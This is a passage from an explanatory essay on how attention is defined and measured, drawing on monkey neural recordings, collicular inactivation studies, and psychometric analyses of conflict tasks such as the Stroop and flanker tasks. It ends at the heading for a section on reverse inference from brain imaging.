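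The same neurons tended to respond to changes in both criterion and sensitivity. Those that changed more with one also changed more with the other, and the effect of sensitivity was about 1.7 times as large. The correlation was about as strong as the noise in the measurements allowed. In V4, by contrast, a neuron's response to one change did not predict its response to the other.

Alternatively, attention might affect prefrontal neurons more strongly in general, making effects of the criterion visible there that were too weak to detect in V4. To test this, Luo and Maunsell compared a statistical model in which the criterion had no average effect in V4 with one in which V4 had a scaled-down copy of the prefrontal pattern. The model with no average effect fitted better for firing rates and shared fluctuations. Even so, about 6.5 per cent of V4 neurons changed their firing significantly with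 the criterion, more than chance would produce, but the increases and decreases cancelled out across the population. A later brain area that used only some of those neurons could still receive information about the criterion from V4.

Whether the prefrontal neurons explain attention depends on whether a change in criterion counts as attention. Luo and Maunsell argue that it does. Many definitions describe attention as selecting a stimulus for closer perception, for memory or for action, and a monkey that lowers its criterion at a location is selecting what appears there as a likely target for an eye movement. Their practical reason is that excluding criterion changes would cast doubt on much of the literature, because most recordings of attention come from tasks in which the animal could have improved by changing its criterion. They also note that the benefit of a cue in Posner's task could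 depend entirely on decisions.

The practical reason is a poor basis for a definition. If earlier experiments did not separate two things, that is a reason to reanalyse them, and the inconvenience of doing so is not evidence that both things are attention. The argument from selection is better, but it assumes that selection for action is enough to count as attention. Someone who thinks of attention as a way of seeing better could accept all the recordings and still say that only the sensitivity sessions were about attention.

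### Paying more attention everywhere

Conversely, an animal's vision can improve everywhere without the animal selecting any one place. Ghosh and Maunsell (2021), in *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity in monkey visual area V4*, gave two monkeys a similar task but always rewarded the left and right sides equally. They switched between small and large rewards after every 120 trials without signalling the change. When the reward was about four times as large, average sensitivity rose from 2.03 to 3.48, about equally on both sides, while the criterion stayed close to 0.

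Of 970 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters), 595 changed their firing significantly, and the units fired more on average. Their trial-to-trial variability and shared fluctuations decreased, as in experiments on selective attention. Ghosh and Maunsell call what changed "attentional intensity". The monkeys were more attentive by the usual signs in V4, but they had not selected one tested location over the other.

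Larger rewards also make animals more alert, and the monkeys' pupils were wider when more juice was on offer. Ghosh and Maunsell tried to separate alertness from attention by comparing early and late trials. Over a session, the pupils and the V4 responses changed, but the monkeys' sensitivity did not. This suggests general alertness can affect V4 without affecting performance. The comparison does not fully separate alertness from attention, because the rewards could have changed both at once.

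### A disagreement about V4

In a more recent monkey experiment, V4 neurons representing a cued location followed the criterion and not sensitivity. Sengupta and Sridharan (2025) describe the experiment in the introduction to their own study, *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making in the human brain*. The monkeys watched four locations, with a cue showing where a change was most likely. When they saw a change, they had to look at the opposite location, so the location they were monitoring differed from the one they were about to look at. The criterion effect appeared at the cued location, and the sensitivity effect appeared at the location where the eyes were about to go.

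In Luo and Maunsell's task, the monkeys looked directly at the patch that had changed, so watching a place and preparing to look there happened together. Their results can't show which of the two is linked to sensitivity. The newer experiment separated them, but it also used a cue instead of rewards and four locations instead of two. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

The researchers who ran the newer experiment proposed that not every change in criterion involves spatial attention. The shifts that Luo and Maunsell produced by rewarding hits more might have been changes in decision strategy unrelated to spatial attention. If so, V4 activity could change with the criterion only when attention causes the change. But anyone could defend any finding about V4 by saying that the wrong kind of criterion change had occurred, so the proposal needs a way to identify attention that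 doesn't rely on V4.

Sengupta and Sridharan tried to supply one by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 24 people. Participants reported whether a striped patch on the left or right had changed its orientation. The rewards on one side stayed fixed, while those on the other changed every 10 to 16 trials without warning. In one session, the changing side gave either larger or smaller rewards overall than the fixed side. In another, average rewards were equal, but the changing side gave a larger reward for either correct "yes" answers or correct "no" answers.

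When the overall reward on the changing side was larger, d′ was 0.43 higher on that side and 0.60 lower on the fixed side than when it was smaller. The criterion did not change significantly on either side. This trade-off suggests that people were dividing a limited resource between the two sides. When the reward instead depended on the answer, the criterion shifted on the changing side, and sensitivity did not follow the rewards.

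The recordings showed all the usual signs of attention to one side when that side paid more, and none of them when the reward depended on the answer. These signs are characteristic responses over the back of the head, an imbalance in slow rhythms between the two halves of the brain, and tiny eye movements towards the attended side. Participants had to monitor the changing side closely in both sessions, yet when the reward depended on the answer they were more sensitive and faster on the fixed side. Sengupta and Sridharan conclude that giving a place priority in decisions does not necessarily draw spatial attention to it.

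This supports the proposal about Luo and Maunsell's monkeys, because both studies shifted the criterion by rewarding one answer more. It doesn't settle whether a criterion shift caused by a cue is attention. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the cue affected bias by making a change more likely at one place, and nobody got a larger reward for answering "yes". The scalp signals aren't a neutral test either, because they too count as signs of attention only because of earlier tasks, and directing people to a location could alter both scores.

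### Worse performance with unchanged visual cortex

The experiments so far compare neural activity with behaviour. To find out whether an area contributes to behaviour, researchers can silence it. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, helps to direct the eyes and also affects performance when the eyes stay still. In 2012 Zénon and Krauzlis injected a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing into one side of the superior colliculus in monkeys. The monkeys then did badly at noticing changes in motion on the affected side of their visual field.

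If the colliculus helped by increasing the response of visual neurons to the cued stimulus, that increase should also have disappeared when the colliculus was silenced. But Herman, Arcizet and Krauzlis (2020), in *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity*, report that neurons in MT and MST, two cortical areas that process motion, responded to the cue as they had before. Since the task depends on signals from these areas, Herman and colleagues think that silencing the colliculus changed how another part of the brain used those signals.

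The interpretation of this result depends on how we measure attention. If we measure it by the response of visual cortex, the monkeys were attending normally and performed badly for another reason, but if we measure it by performance, their attention had failed and the cortical response was not enough to produce it.

MT and MST are only two of the brain's visual areas, so the effect might have been elsewhere. Ahmadlou, Zweifel and Heimel (2018), in *Functional modulation of primary visual cortex by the superior colliculus in the mouse*, partly silenced the upper layers of the superior colliculus in mice that had no task to perform. In awake mice, the responses of primary visual cortex to stimuli of the optimal size fell by 18 per cent. Mice watching stripes are very different from monkeys judging motion for a reward, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the monkeys' visual cortex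 as a whole was unaffected.

The collicular deficit also raises the question of whether the colliculus affects sensitivity or bias. Luo and Maunsell suggested in 2015 that Zénon and Krauzlis's result makes sense if visual cortex controls sensitivity and the colliculus controls the criterion. Monkeys could then lose the change in criterion but keep the change in cortex. Banerjee and colleagues describe a modelling study that reanalysed earlier experiments stimulating or silencing the colliculus and concluded that the colliculus affected only bias. Two other experiments found that collicular activity varied with the criterion. However, Herman and colleagues cite evidence that silencing the colliculus abolishes the improvement in sensitivity that a cue normally produces.

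Their own task shows how such a disagreement can arise. Monkeys had to release a joystick if the motion changed at the cued location and keep holding it if the motion changed at the other one. When the cue was on the affected side, the hit rate fell in all 13 sessions, and false alarms rose overall. A change in a single criterion would have moved both rates in the same direction, so this looks like a loss of sensitivity. For example, with invented figures, if the hit rate fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.10 to 0.20, d′ would drop from 2.12 to 1.09.

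But a hit is a response to a change on the affected side, while a false alarm is a response to a change on the unaffected side. If the monkeys became less willing to respond to the affected side and more willing to respond to the unaffected side, both rates would change as in the example, even if the evidence from each side was as good as before. Combining the two rates in one formula would make this bias look like a loss of sensitivity. A model with a criterion for each location could separate the two effects, but only if the task provides enough information about errors at each location.

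### Comparing the colliculus with the cortex

Comparing two areas requires similar care. In *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018) silenced the colliculus 46 times and the frontal eye field, an area of frontal cortex that also helps direct the eyes, 23 times. They also ran 30 sham sessions for comparison. Two monkeys watched patches of moving dots on the left and right and released a joystick if either changed direction.

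An injection that silences most of a small structure may silence only part of a large one, so equal doses would not give a fair comparison of the colliculus and the frontal eye field. Bollimunta and colleagues instead measured how much each injection slowed eye movements to the affected side in a separate task, and compared this with how much it worsened detection on that side relative to the other. Every further 10 ms of slowing went with about 3 percentage points more imbalance in detection for the colliculus, but only 0.8 points for the frontal eye field. Injections in the frontal eye field also had to slow eye movements about twice as much as those in the colliculus before detection suffered.

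The researchers acknowledge that this comparison assumes equal slowing means equal suppression of the two areas. If eye movements depend more on the frontal eye field, less suppression there would produce the same slowing, and the comparison would underestimate that area's importance for attention.

The score for detection was the difference in hit rates between the two sides, so a change in either sensitivity or bias could have altered it. In some sessions the researchers also varied the size of the change in motion and found that monkeys needed a larger change on the affected side. A stricter criterion on that side could also have produced this result. The experiment supports the claim that the colliculus is important for performance in this task, but doesn't show which component of performance the colliculus affects.

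### Where the colliculus may act

Herman and colleagues looked for the effect in the head of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from visual cortex and, indirectly, from the colliculus. This part of the caudate contributes to choosing among stimuli and to controlling movement. They recorded there before and after silencing the colliculus on one side.

Silencing the colliculus on the same side of the brain as the recorded neurons markedly changed the neurons' preferences. Among the 141 neurons that the researchers could follow throughout, the share that fired more when the cue was on the opposite side of the visual field, where that colliculus has its influence, fell from 45 to 16 per cent. Silencing the colliculus on the other side of the brain also impaired the monkeys' performance, but it made little difference to the recorded neurons. Poor performance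 alone is therefore unlikely to explain the changes, although only four sessions tested this comparison.

These results are consistent with a route in which visual cortex supplies evidence and the colliculus affects how the caudate uses it. But Herman and colleagues did not show that the altered caudate activity caused the poor performance. That would require changing the caudate's activity directly, for example by restoring its usual preferences while the colliculus was silent and checking whether the monkeys improved. They also did not record from visual cortex in these sessions, so the claim that it remained normal rests on the 2012 experiment.

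### How one change in neurons can alter both scores

Two scores may not need two mechanisms, as one computer model suggests. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) used VGG-16, an image-classification network that is now long out of date. They multiplied each artificial neuron's response by a factor, called a gain, that was larger for neurons that normally responded more strongly to whatever the network was supposed to attend to. The task was to judge whether stripes of a given orientation were present in a given quarter of an image.

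The researchers imposed the gain themselves, so they knew exactly what had changed. Sensitivity rose most when they favoured a location, and the criterion fell most when they favoured an orientation, because the orientation gain made every image look a little more like the target. But both kinds of gain altered both scores.

Suppose a group of neurons gives an average response of 10 without a target and 12 with one, with a standard deviation of 2, and a later stage reports a target when the response exceeds 12. Then sensitivity (d′) is 1 and the criterion (c) is 0.5. If a gain of 1.2 raises the average responses to 12 and 14.4, and the noise is added after the gain and so stays the same, d′ rises to 1.2 and c falls to −0.6 with the threshold still at 12. The hit rate rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and the false-alarm rate from 16 to 50 per cent. If the gain multiplied the noise as well, d′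 would remain at 1 and only the criterion would change.

The later stage could also respond by raising its threshold. In the example with constant noise, a threshold of 14.2 would bring c back to 0.5. A researcher would then find a pure change in sensitivity, even though the neurons' gain had lowered the criterion and the later stage had raised it again.

Lindsay and Miller suggest that something like this may have happened in Luo and Maunsell's first experiment. To raise sensitivity at a location without changing the criterion, Luo and Maunsell had to reward correct rejections there relatively more. This change in rewards might have offset a fall in the criterion that the stronger V4 responses would otherwise have caused. V4 could therefore influence the criterion even if its activity did not follow c. This objection is weaker for the sessions in which the monkeys' criterion did change.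 It moved a long way while average V4 activity stayed about the same, so activity elsewhere, or in a minority of V4 neurons, must be able to move it.

The model also raised doubts about whether gain changes in V4 are large enough to explain the improvement in performance. To reproduce the improvement in one monkey experiment, Lindsay and Miller had to change the network's activity by about 12 per cent, but the V4 neurons in that experiment had changed by only 3.6 per cent. They suggest that changes in other areas, or in how neurons fluctuate together, accounted for the rest. VGG-16 is a crude model of a monkey's visual system, so the gap could also result from a fault in the model.

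### What each result explains

If attention means *sensory gain*, a task-dependent change in how strongly visual neurons respond to a stimulus, then recordings from V4, MT and MST measure attention, and we need to explain how the gain arises. By this definition, the monkeys with a silenced colliculus were still attending, because MT and MST still showed the gain. The colliculus therefore explains how attention affects behaviour, not attention itself. There may also be more than one gain to explain. Wang, Nandy and Jadi (2023), in *Laminar compartmentalization of attention modulation in area V4*, found that attention especially boosted responses to faint stimuli in the upper layers of V4, but increased responses to faint and strong stimuli alike in the deep layers. These results came from neurons that were probably excitatory, and from a cueing task that did not separate sensitivity from criterion.

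If attention means *improved sensitivity*, the V4 activity in both of Maunsell's reward experiments and the sensitivity-related activity in prefrontal cortex are candidates for part of the mechanism. So far, the evidence shows only that this activity and sensitivity change together. Most of the improvement in the usual monkey task would no longer count as attention. The V4 activity in the experiment where monkeys looked away from the change would not explain attention at the cued place, because it did not follow sensitivity there. The colliculus would belong to the mechanism only if silencing it reduces sensitivity, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

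If attention is *selection for a decision*, the colliculus and caudate become central to explaining it, and criterion-related activity in prefrontal cortex is part of the explanation. On this view, Luo and Maunsell's monkeys attended differently when they lowered their criterion, although their average V4 activity did not change. Ghosh and Maunsell's monkeys improved equally on both sides and had not changed what they selected, so the increase in their V4 activity would have to be called something other than attention. Sengupta and Sridharan's participants are harder to classify because they applied a different rule for answering to the changing side, which could count as selecting a location or merely as preferring an answer.

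None of these recordings can show which definition of attention is right, and some researchers would redefine the word or stop using it. Experimenters can still make their data useful to people who disagree with them by reporting hits and false alarms separately for each location. The hit rate alone doesn't measure attention under any of the three definitions, because it can rise without a change in visual responses, better sensitivity, or one location gaining priority over another.

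## Testing whether different attention tasks measure the same thing

Psychologists can test a construct without recording from the brain. They give the same people several tasks that should all measure it, and check whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. They have done this most often with *attentional control*, the ability to stay focused on a goal despite distraction.

Most of the tasks involve conflict. In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "green" printed in red and have to name the print colour. In the flanker task, they report which way the middle arrow in a row points and ignore the arrows beside it. In the Simon task, they have to ignore where a stimulus appears. A trial is *incongruent* if the distracting feature suggests the wrong answer and *congruent* if it suggests the right one. The usual score is the *congruency effect*, the response time on incongruent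 trials minus the time on congruent ones. People with good attentional control should have small congruency effects on all these tasks.

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this system of laws a *nomological network*. They did not think that a single comparison could establish a construct.

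They gave the example of a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) But ambitious students might also sweat at bad news about an exam, so the test could be measuring academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt thinking. Scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although a measure of ambition should correlate with both. These low correlations therefore support the anxiety interpretation as much as the higher ones do.

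A network can also justify a "bootstraps" effect like the one that put Binet's intelligence scale above the teachers' judgments. Cronbach and Meehl's other example, the thermometer, is more convincing. People first judged temperature by touch, and the height of a mercury column roughly matched their judgments. Different observers then got the same readings from the column, and those readings made nature look more regular. For example, samples of one material melted at almost the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. People came to trust the thermometer over touch because of this further evidence, which did not come from touch.

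An expected correlation may fail to appear because the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed. If two tests of one construct fail to correlate, either test or the construct itself may be at fault, and the result does not show which. A researcher may then split the construct, for example into several types of anxiety, but must collect new data to test the revision. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used networks of expected correlations to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

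### Separating the construct from the method

Two scores can also agree because researchers obtained them in the same way. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. The invented example below gives correlations for children's attention and memory, each measured by a computer task and by a teacher's rating, with reliabilities in brackets.

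| | Attention, task | Memory, task | Attention, rating | Memory, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, task | (0.80) | | | |
| Memory, task | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Attention, rating | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Memory, rating | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

The two measures of attention correlate 0.55 and the two measures of memory 0.50, even though the methods differ. These correlations are higher than those between different constructs measured by the same method (0.30 and 0.35), and the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods are lowest (both 0.15), as they should be. If the teachers' ratings of attention and memory had correlated 0.75 and the two measures of attention only 0.20, the teachers would probably have been rating their general impression of each child.

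The matrix is a stricter test than agreement between two tasks, but researchers have to decide beforehand which constructs and methods are different. If the memory task requires a lot of attention, its correlation of 0.30 with the attention task reflects attention as well as the use of computers. Conversely, most conflict tasks use key presses, response times and the same subtraction, so a correlation between them could come from the shared method.

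### Why noisy scores hide correlations

Tasks that measure the same ability can still correlate weakly if their scores are unreliable. When the errors on two tasks are unrelated:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Here r(true) is the correlation that researchers would find if they could measure both abilities without error. If it is 0.7, and the tasks have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about:

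0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.31

A researcher who knows the reliabilities can reverse the calculation and recover 0.7. But the correction also magnifies the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. With 100 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, which becomes 0.27 to 1.07 after correction. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the data would be compatible with anything from a weak relation to a perfect one.

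The Stroop effect can be unreliable even though almost everyone shows it. Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner explained why in 2018, after retesting people on seven classic tasks, including Posner's cueing task. The reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were low.

Suppose that congruency effects average 60 ms, that people's true effects differ with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and that the error in measuring each person has a standard deviation of 15 ms. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences:

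10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31

With 50 participants, the average effect would have a standard error of about 2.5 ms, so nobody would doubt that it was real, but the ranking of individuals would still be mostly noise. If the true effects varied more between people, with a standard deviation of 30 ms, reliability would rise to 0.80, but the average would be less precise. Experimenters favour tasks on which everyone behaves alike, which makes those tasks bad at measuring differences between people.

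Subtracting the average response time on congruent trials from the average on incongruent trials gives a less reliable score than either average. People who are slow on one kind of trial are usually slow on the other, so the subtraction removes most of the difference between people but keeps the noise from both averages. If each average has a reliability of 0.90, the two have equal variance, and they correlate 0.85, the reliability of the difference is (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.33.

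### Looking for a common factor

*Latent-variable analysis* uses the correlations among scores on several tasks to estimate what the tasks share. It assumes that an unobserved variable, called a *factor*, influences every score, and that anything else affecting a score is either specific to that task or random error. A task's *loading* is its correlation with the factor. In the simplest model, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, so tasks with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should have a correlation of 0.30.

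Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, then check how well the model fits. With only three tasks, there are three correlations and three loadings, so the model fits perfectly whenever it has a solution. In that case, researchers have to judge the factor by its loadings. If one task has a much higher loading than the rest, the factor mostly represents that task.

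### The diffusion-model study

Studies using this method have often failed to find a convincing factor of attentional control. Defenders of such a factor blame noise and scores that ignore accuracy. People with the same ability may differ in speed because some are more cautious and make fewer mistakes. In *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs Explained*, Hedge, Powell and colleagues combined 114 effects and found that the amount people slow down is a poor guide to how many more errors they make on the same task.

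Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional*, tried to remove both problems. They used the diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up on each trial until it reaches one of two boundaries and triggers a response. The model estimates three main quantities from each person's response times and errors:

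- The *drift rate* is how fast evidence for the correct response builds up. A higher rate makes a person both faster and more accurate.
- The *boundary separation* is how much evidence the person requires. A larger separation makes them slower but more accurate, so it measures caution.
- The *non-decision time* covers seeing the stimulus and making the movement.

A misleading distractor should lower the drift rate, and people with good attentional control should show a smaller reduction. Rey-Mermet and colleagues therefore looked for a common factor in these reductions across tasks. They estimated each person's parameters and the correlations between tasks in a single model, rather than calculating the correlations from noisy scores. The model also used everyone's data to improve each person's estimates.

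They reanalysed six groups from three earlier studies, 1,289 people in all. The first two groups did eight tasks: two Stroop tasks, two flanker tasks, the Simon task, a task of identifying the small letters that make up a large one, and two in which a hidden arrow precedes a visible one. The other groups did three or four Stroop and flanker tasks.

| Group | People | Tasks | Correlations between drift-rate reductions | Factor of attentional control | Factor of caution |
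|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 120 | 8 | −0.14 to 0.26 | Mostly one task | Yes |
| Older adults | 143 | 8 | −0.25 to 0.27 | No | No |
| Three-task experiment 1 | 178 | 3 | −0.02 to 0.14 | No | Yes |
| Three-task experiment 2 | 195 | 3 | 0.14 to 0.31 | Moderate, uncertain | Yes |
| Three-task experiment 3 | 210 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.30 | Mostly one task | Yes |
| Four-task study | 443 | 4 | 0.00 to 0.32 | Moderate, uncertain | Only without one task |

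The three-task experiments show two ways a common factor can fail. In experiment 3, the correlations were 0.17, 0.26 and 0.30, which imply loadings of about 0.68 for the flanker task, 0.44 for the spatial Stroop task and 0.38 for the colour Stroop task. The factor would explain nearly half of the variation in the flanker measure but only about a seventh in the colour Stroop measure. In experiment 1, two correlations were positive and one was slightly negative. No three loadings can produce that pattern, so the model had no solution.

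Rey-Mermet and colleagues also tried an approach that avoids subtraction. They let a general factor influence the drift rates on all trials, and added a second factor that influenced only the trials requiring more control. In the five groups where they could estimate the second factor, it accounted for between 4 and 13 per cent of the variance in the combined scores, less than the 20 per cent or so they had required. They still found no coherent factor when they changed the baseline, left out tasks that the diffusion model fitted badly, or allowed separate Stroop and flanker factors.

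Caution, by contrast, was consistent across tasks, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.60 in experiment 3. This shows that groups of this size are large enough to detect a factor when tasks have enough in common. It also suggests that response times could correlate across tasks because some people are careful on every task. But a person's caution is easier to estimate than a small change in drift rate, so the study could still have missed a common factor in drift rate changes.

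Rey-Mermet and colleagues conclude that psychologists need to rethink either the tasks or the construct, and that measurement is not the main problem. An earlier study, which used a diffusion model designed for conflict tasks, supports them. The model's parameters for handling conflict correlated at only 0.04 on average across tasks.

Their results are less negative than this conclusion suggests. The probability that all three correlations were positive was 86 per cent in experiment 2 and 97 per cent in experiment 3. In the four-task study, it was 99 per cent once they left out the spatial Stroop task. These tasks probably measure something in common, although a correlation of 0.3 means that one score accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in another.

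The results from the two eight-task groups deserve less weight. The diffusion model reproduced individual differences in error costs poorly in these groups. It also estimated 630 correlations together, assuming that every possible set of them was equally likely. Most possible sets of that size contain only small correlations, so this assumption gave each correlation a 95 per cent chance of lying between about −0.32 and 0.32 before any data came in. Many of the final intervals are almost as wide, so the data from these groups did little to rule out a modest correlation.

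### Tasks and constructs with misleading names

The spatial Stroop task correlated 0.31 and 0.30 with the flanker task in experiments 2 and 3, but only 0.04 and 0.00 with the two flanker tasks in the four-task study. The studies used the name "spatial Stroop" for different tasks. In the three-task experiments, people responded to a direction word such as "left" and ignored its position. In the four-task study, they responded to the word's position relative to an asterisk and ignored what it said. This may not explain the discrepancy, because the studies differed in other ways too, but pooling their spatial Stroop results would combine tasks with opposite instructions.

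In 1927, Truman Kelley warned against assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name (the *jingle fallacy*), or different things because their names differ (the *jangle fallacy*). Readers can easily commit the jangle fallacy with attentional control because researchers also call it cognitive control, executive control, executive attention and executive functions. A reader might take findings about "executive attention" and "cognitive control" as two discoveries when both studies used the same Stroop task.

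Factor analysis doesn't solve this problem, because researchers have to name the factors themselves. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an investigator who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities share a factor, and names the factor skill with words. Then a block-arranging test with mimed instructions loads heavily on the same factor, and the name no longer fits. Brick, Hood and colleagues (2021), in *Illusory Essences*, argue that psychologists often treat a label as if it identified an inner cause. Naming a factor "attentional control" makes this mistake easy, as the term "salience" did in Hommel's example.

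### The case for better tasks

Randall Engle's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology defends the concept of attentional control and blames the tasks used to measure it. In 2021, Draheim and colleagues in this group tried measures that do not depend on differences in response time. One method gave people a deadline for responding. If they answered at least 15 of 16 trials correctly, they had less time on the next set, and otherwise they had more. Their score was the final deadline. People who rushed and made mistakes got a longer deadline, so hurrying alone could not improve their score. Draheim and colleagues found a coherent factor using these measures.

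In 2023 Burgoyne and colleagues introduced "squared" versions of the Stroop, flanker and Simon tasks, which add a second conflict to each task. In the squared Stroop task, people might see "red" printed in blue, above two other coloured words. They have to choose the word that says "blue", whatever colour it is printed in. They have 90 seconds to score as many points as they can, gaining one for each correct answer and losing one for each mistake.

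A later study, *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, tested these tasks alongside more traditional measures of attention control. Both sets were reliable, correlated with one another and formed factors. They also correlated with working memory capacity and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers reject abandoning the construct. But they deliberately left out conflict tasks scored by differences in response time, and accept that the ordinary Stroop, Simon and flanker effects may be specific to each task or unreliable.

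The two sides therefore used different evidence. Rey-Mermet and colleagues analysed only tasks with comparable congruent and incongruent trials, and had to exclude deadline tasks because a deadline cuts off the slow responses that the diffusion model needs. They also excluded the antisaccade task, a popular measure in which people look away from a sudden flash. The Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention*, a summary for general readers, also counts withholding a response to one stimulus and comparing each item with one shown a few trials earlier as measures of attentional control. Rey-Mermet and colleagues' analysis included neither task, so it can't rule out that attentional control in this wider sense is a single ability.

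The main disagreement is about what a score should exclude. Rey-Mermet and colleagues object that Draheim's deadline depends on both congruent and incongruent trials, so it measures how quickly and accurately someone does the whole task. In their experiment 3, drift rates on congruent trials correlated 0.25 to 0.44 across tasks, even though the distractors on those trials pointed to the right answer. Overall scores could therefore produce a factor without measuring resistance to distraction. In an earlier experiment, they set each person's deadline using trials without conflict, then compared errors on incongruent and congruent trials. They found no coherent factor, though they concede that deadlines may change how people approach a task.

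The squared tasks face a similar objection. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, their factor correlated more strongly with processing speed than it did in Burgoyne's study, and more strongly than the traditional tasks' factor did. Suppose, hypothetically, that this correlation were 0.6. If speed is no part of attentional control, at least 36 per cent of the factor's reliable variance would then be irrelevant to the construct. Cronbach and Meehl made the same kind of argument about tests of creativity.

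People might do well on speed tests partly because they control their attention well. Tsukahara (2025) contrasts the theory that faster processing makes people more intelligent with theories that give attention control a central role. A correlation between the squared tasks and speed is compatible with both.

Subtraction also assumes that congruent trials need little attentional control. Someone who keeps the instructions in mind through a long, boring session may do better on every trial, so subtracting the congruent trials would remove part of the ability researchers want to measure. Difference scores may therefore leave out some attentional control, while overall scores probably include things other than attentional control. Researchers need to know what attentional control does before they can choose the right baseline.

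Researchers may also be able to improve the old tasks. Moretti, Koch and Hornjak (2025), in *Quality over quantity*, concentrated on trials with strong conflict. Conflict usually has less effect on a trial that follows an incongruent one, so averaging over all trials can weaken the score. Their revised scoring improved reliability and strengthened the correlations between tasks. If other laboratories confirm this, the weak correlations would be partly due to which trials researchers counted.

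### What a common factor cannot show

Even a strong factor would not prove that attentional control causes the scores. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Correlations cannot establish this. Brick and colleagues point out that variables may correlate because they have one common cause or because they influence one another. For example, people who remember the instructions might make fewer mistakes, stay motivated as a result, and so find the instructions easier to remember. Their scores on every task could then rise together without one shared ability causing the rise.

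A factor also describes differences between people, so it need not correspond to a mechanism within each person. In a group aged from 20 to 90, hearing and leg strength would correlate because both decline with age, even though they depend on different mechanisms. Conversely, if everyone used the same mechanism to resolve conflict in the Stroop and flanker tasks, and it worked equally well in everyone, it would produce no correlation between the scores. They would differ only because of noise and other abilities. Rey-Mermet and colleagues' results therefore count against using one conflict task to rank people on a general ability, but they do not show that the tasks engage different mechanisms.

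To test from behaviour whether attention tasks share a mechanism, researchers would have to change something within the same people. Cronbach and Meehl recommended testing people again after an experimental intervention. If a drug made someone more distractible on both the Stroop and flanker tasks without slowing their responses on trials that have no distractors, that would be some evidence for a shared mechanism. But the drug might act on two separate mechanisms at once, which would produce the same behavioural scores.

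## Using brain data to decide which constructs are real

Two tasks can engage the same mechanism even if people's scores on them do not correlate, so many researchers use brain data to find out what the tasks share. The tasks may engage the same capacity if they activate the same brain regions, and different capacities if brain damage impairs performance on only one of them. Some researchers want to go further and use brain data to rewrite psychology's *cognitive ontology*, the list of capacities into which it divides the mind.

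### From an active region to a mental process

In a *reverse inference*, researchers conclude from brain activity that a particular mental process occurred. For example, researchers scanned rats that were suckling pups or receiving cocaine. The striatum, a deep brain structure that other studies had linked to reward, was more active during suckling, so the researchers concluded that rats find suckling more rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, gives this example and says that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, contains similar reasoning.

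The conclusion does not follow logically, since something other than reward could activate the striatum. It may still be more likely than it was before, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If A means that a task engages attention:

P(A | active) = P(active | A) × P(A) / [P(active | A) × P(A) + P(active | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is the *prior*, the probability that the researcher gave to attention before seeing the scan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region is active in 60 per cent of attention tasks and 30 per cent of other tasks. If the prior is 0.5, finding the region active raises the probability of attention to:

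(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

If the prior is 0.2, the same activity raises the probability only to 0.33. In both cases the odds double, from 1:1 to 2:1 and from 1:4 to 1:2. This multiplier is the *Bayes factor*, here 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Researchers often use reverse inference to explain activity they did not expect, in a task they did not design to engage the process they infer. The prior is then low, and even after seeing the activity they should often conclude that the process was probably absent.

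Poldrack estimated a Bayes factor for the common inference that people are using language when Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is active. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19 per cent) and 199 of 2,353 others (8 per cent). The Bayes factor was 2.3, enough to raise a prior probability of language use from 0.5 to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

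The result depended on how much of the brain he counted as Broca's area. He used a cube 20 mm wide. With a 4 mm cube the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with a 40 mm cube it fell to 1.7. Smaller regions are more selective, but the region researchers usually call Broca's area is about as large as a 28 mm cube.

Some regions are active in so many tasks that their activity is hardly evidence for any one process. In his slides *Inferring mental states from imaging data*, Poldrack shows that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds in studies of attention, errors, conflict, difficulty, interference, pain, the sounds of words and holding information in mind.

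### Where the rates come from

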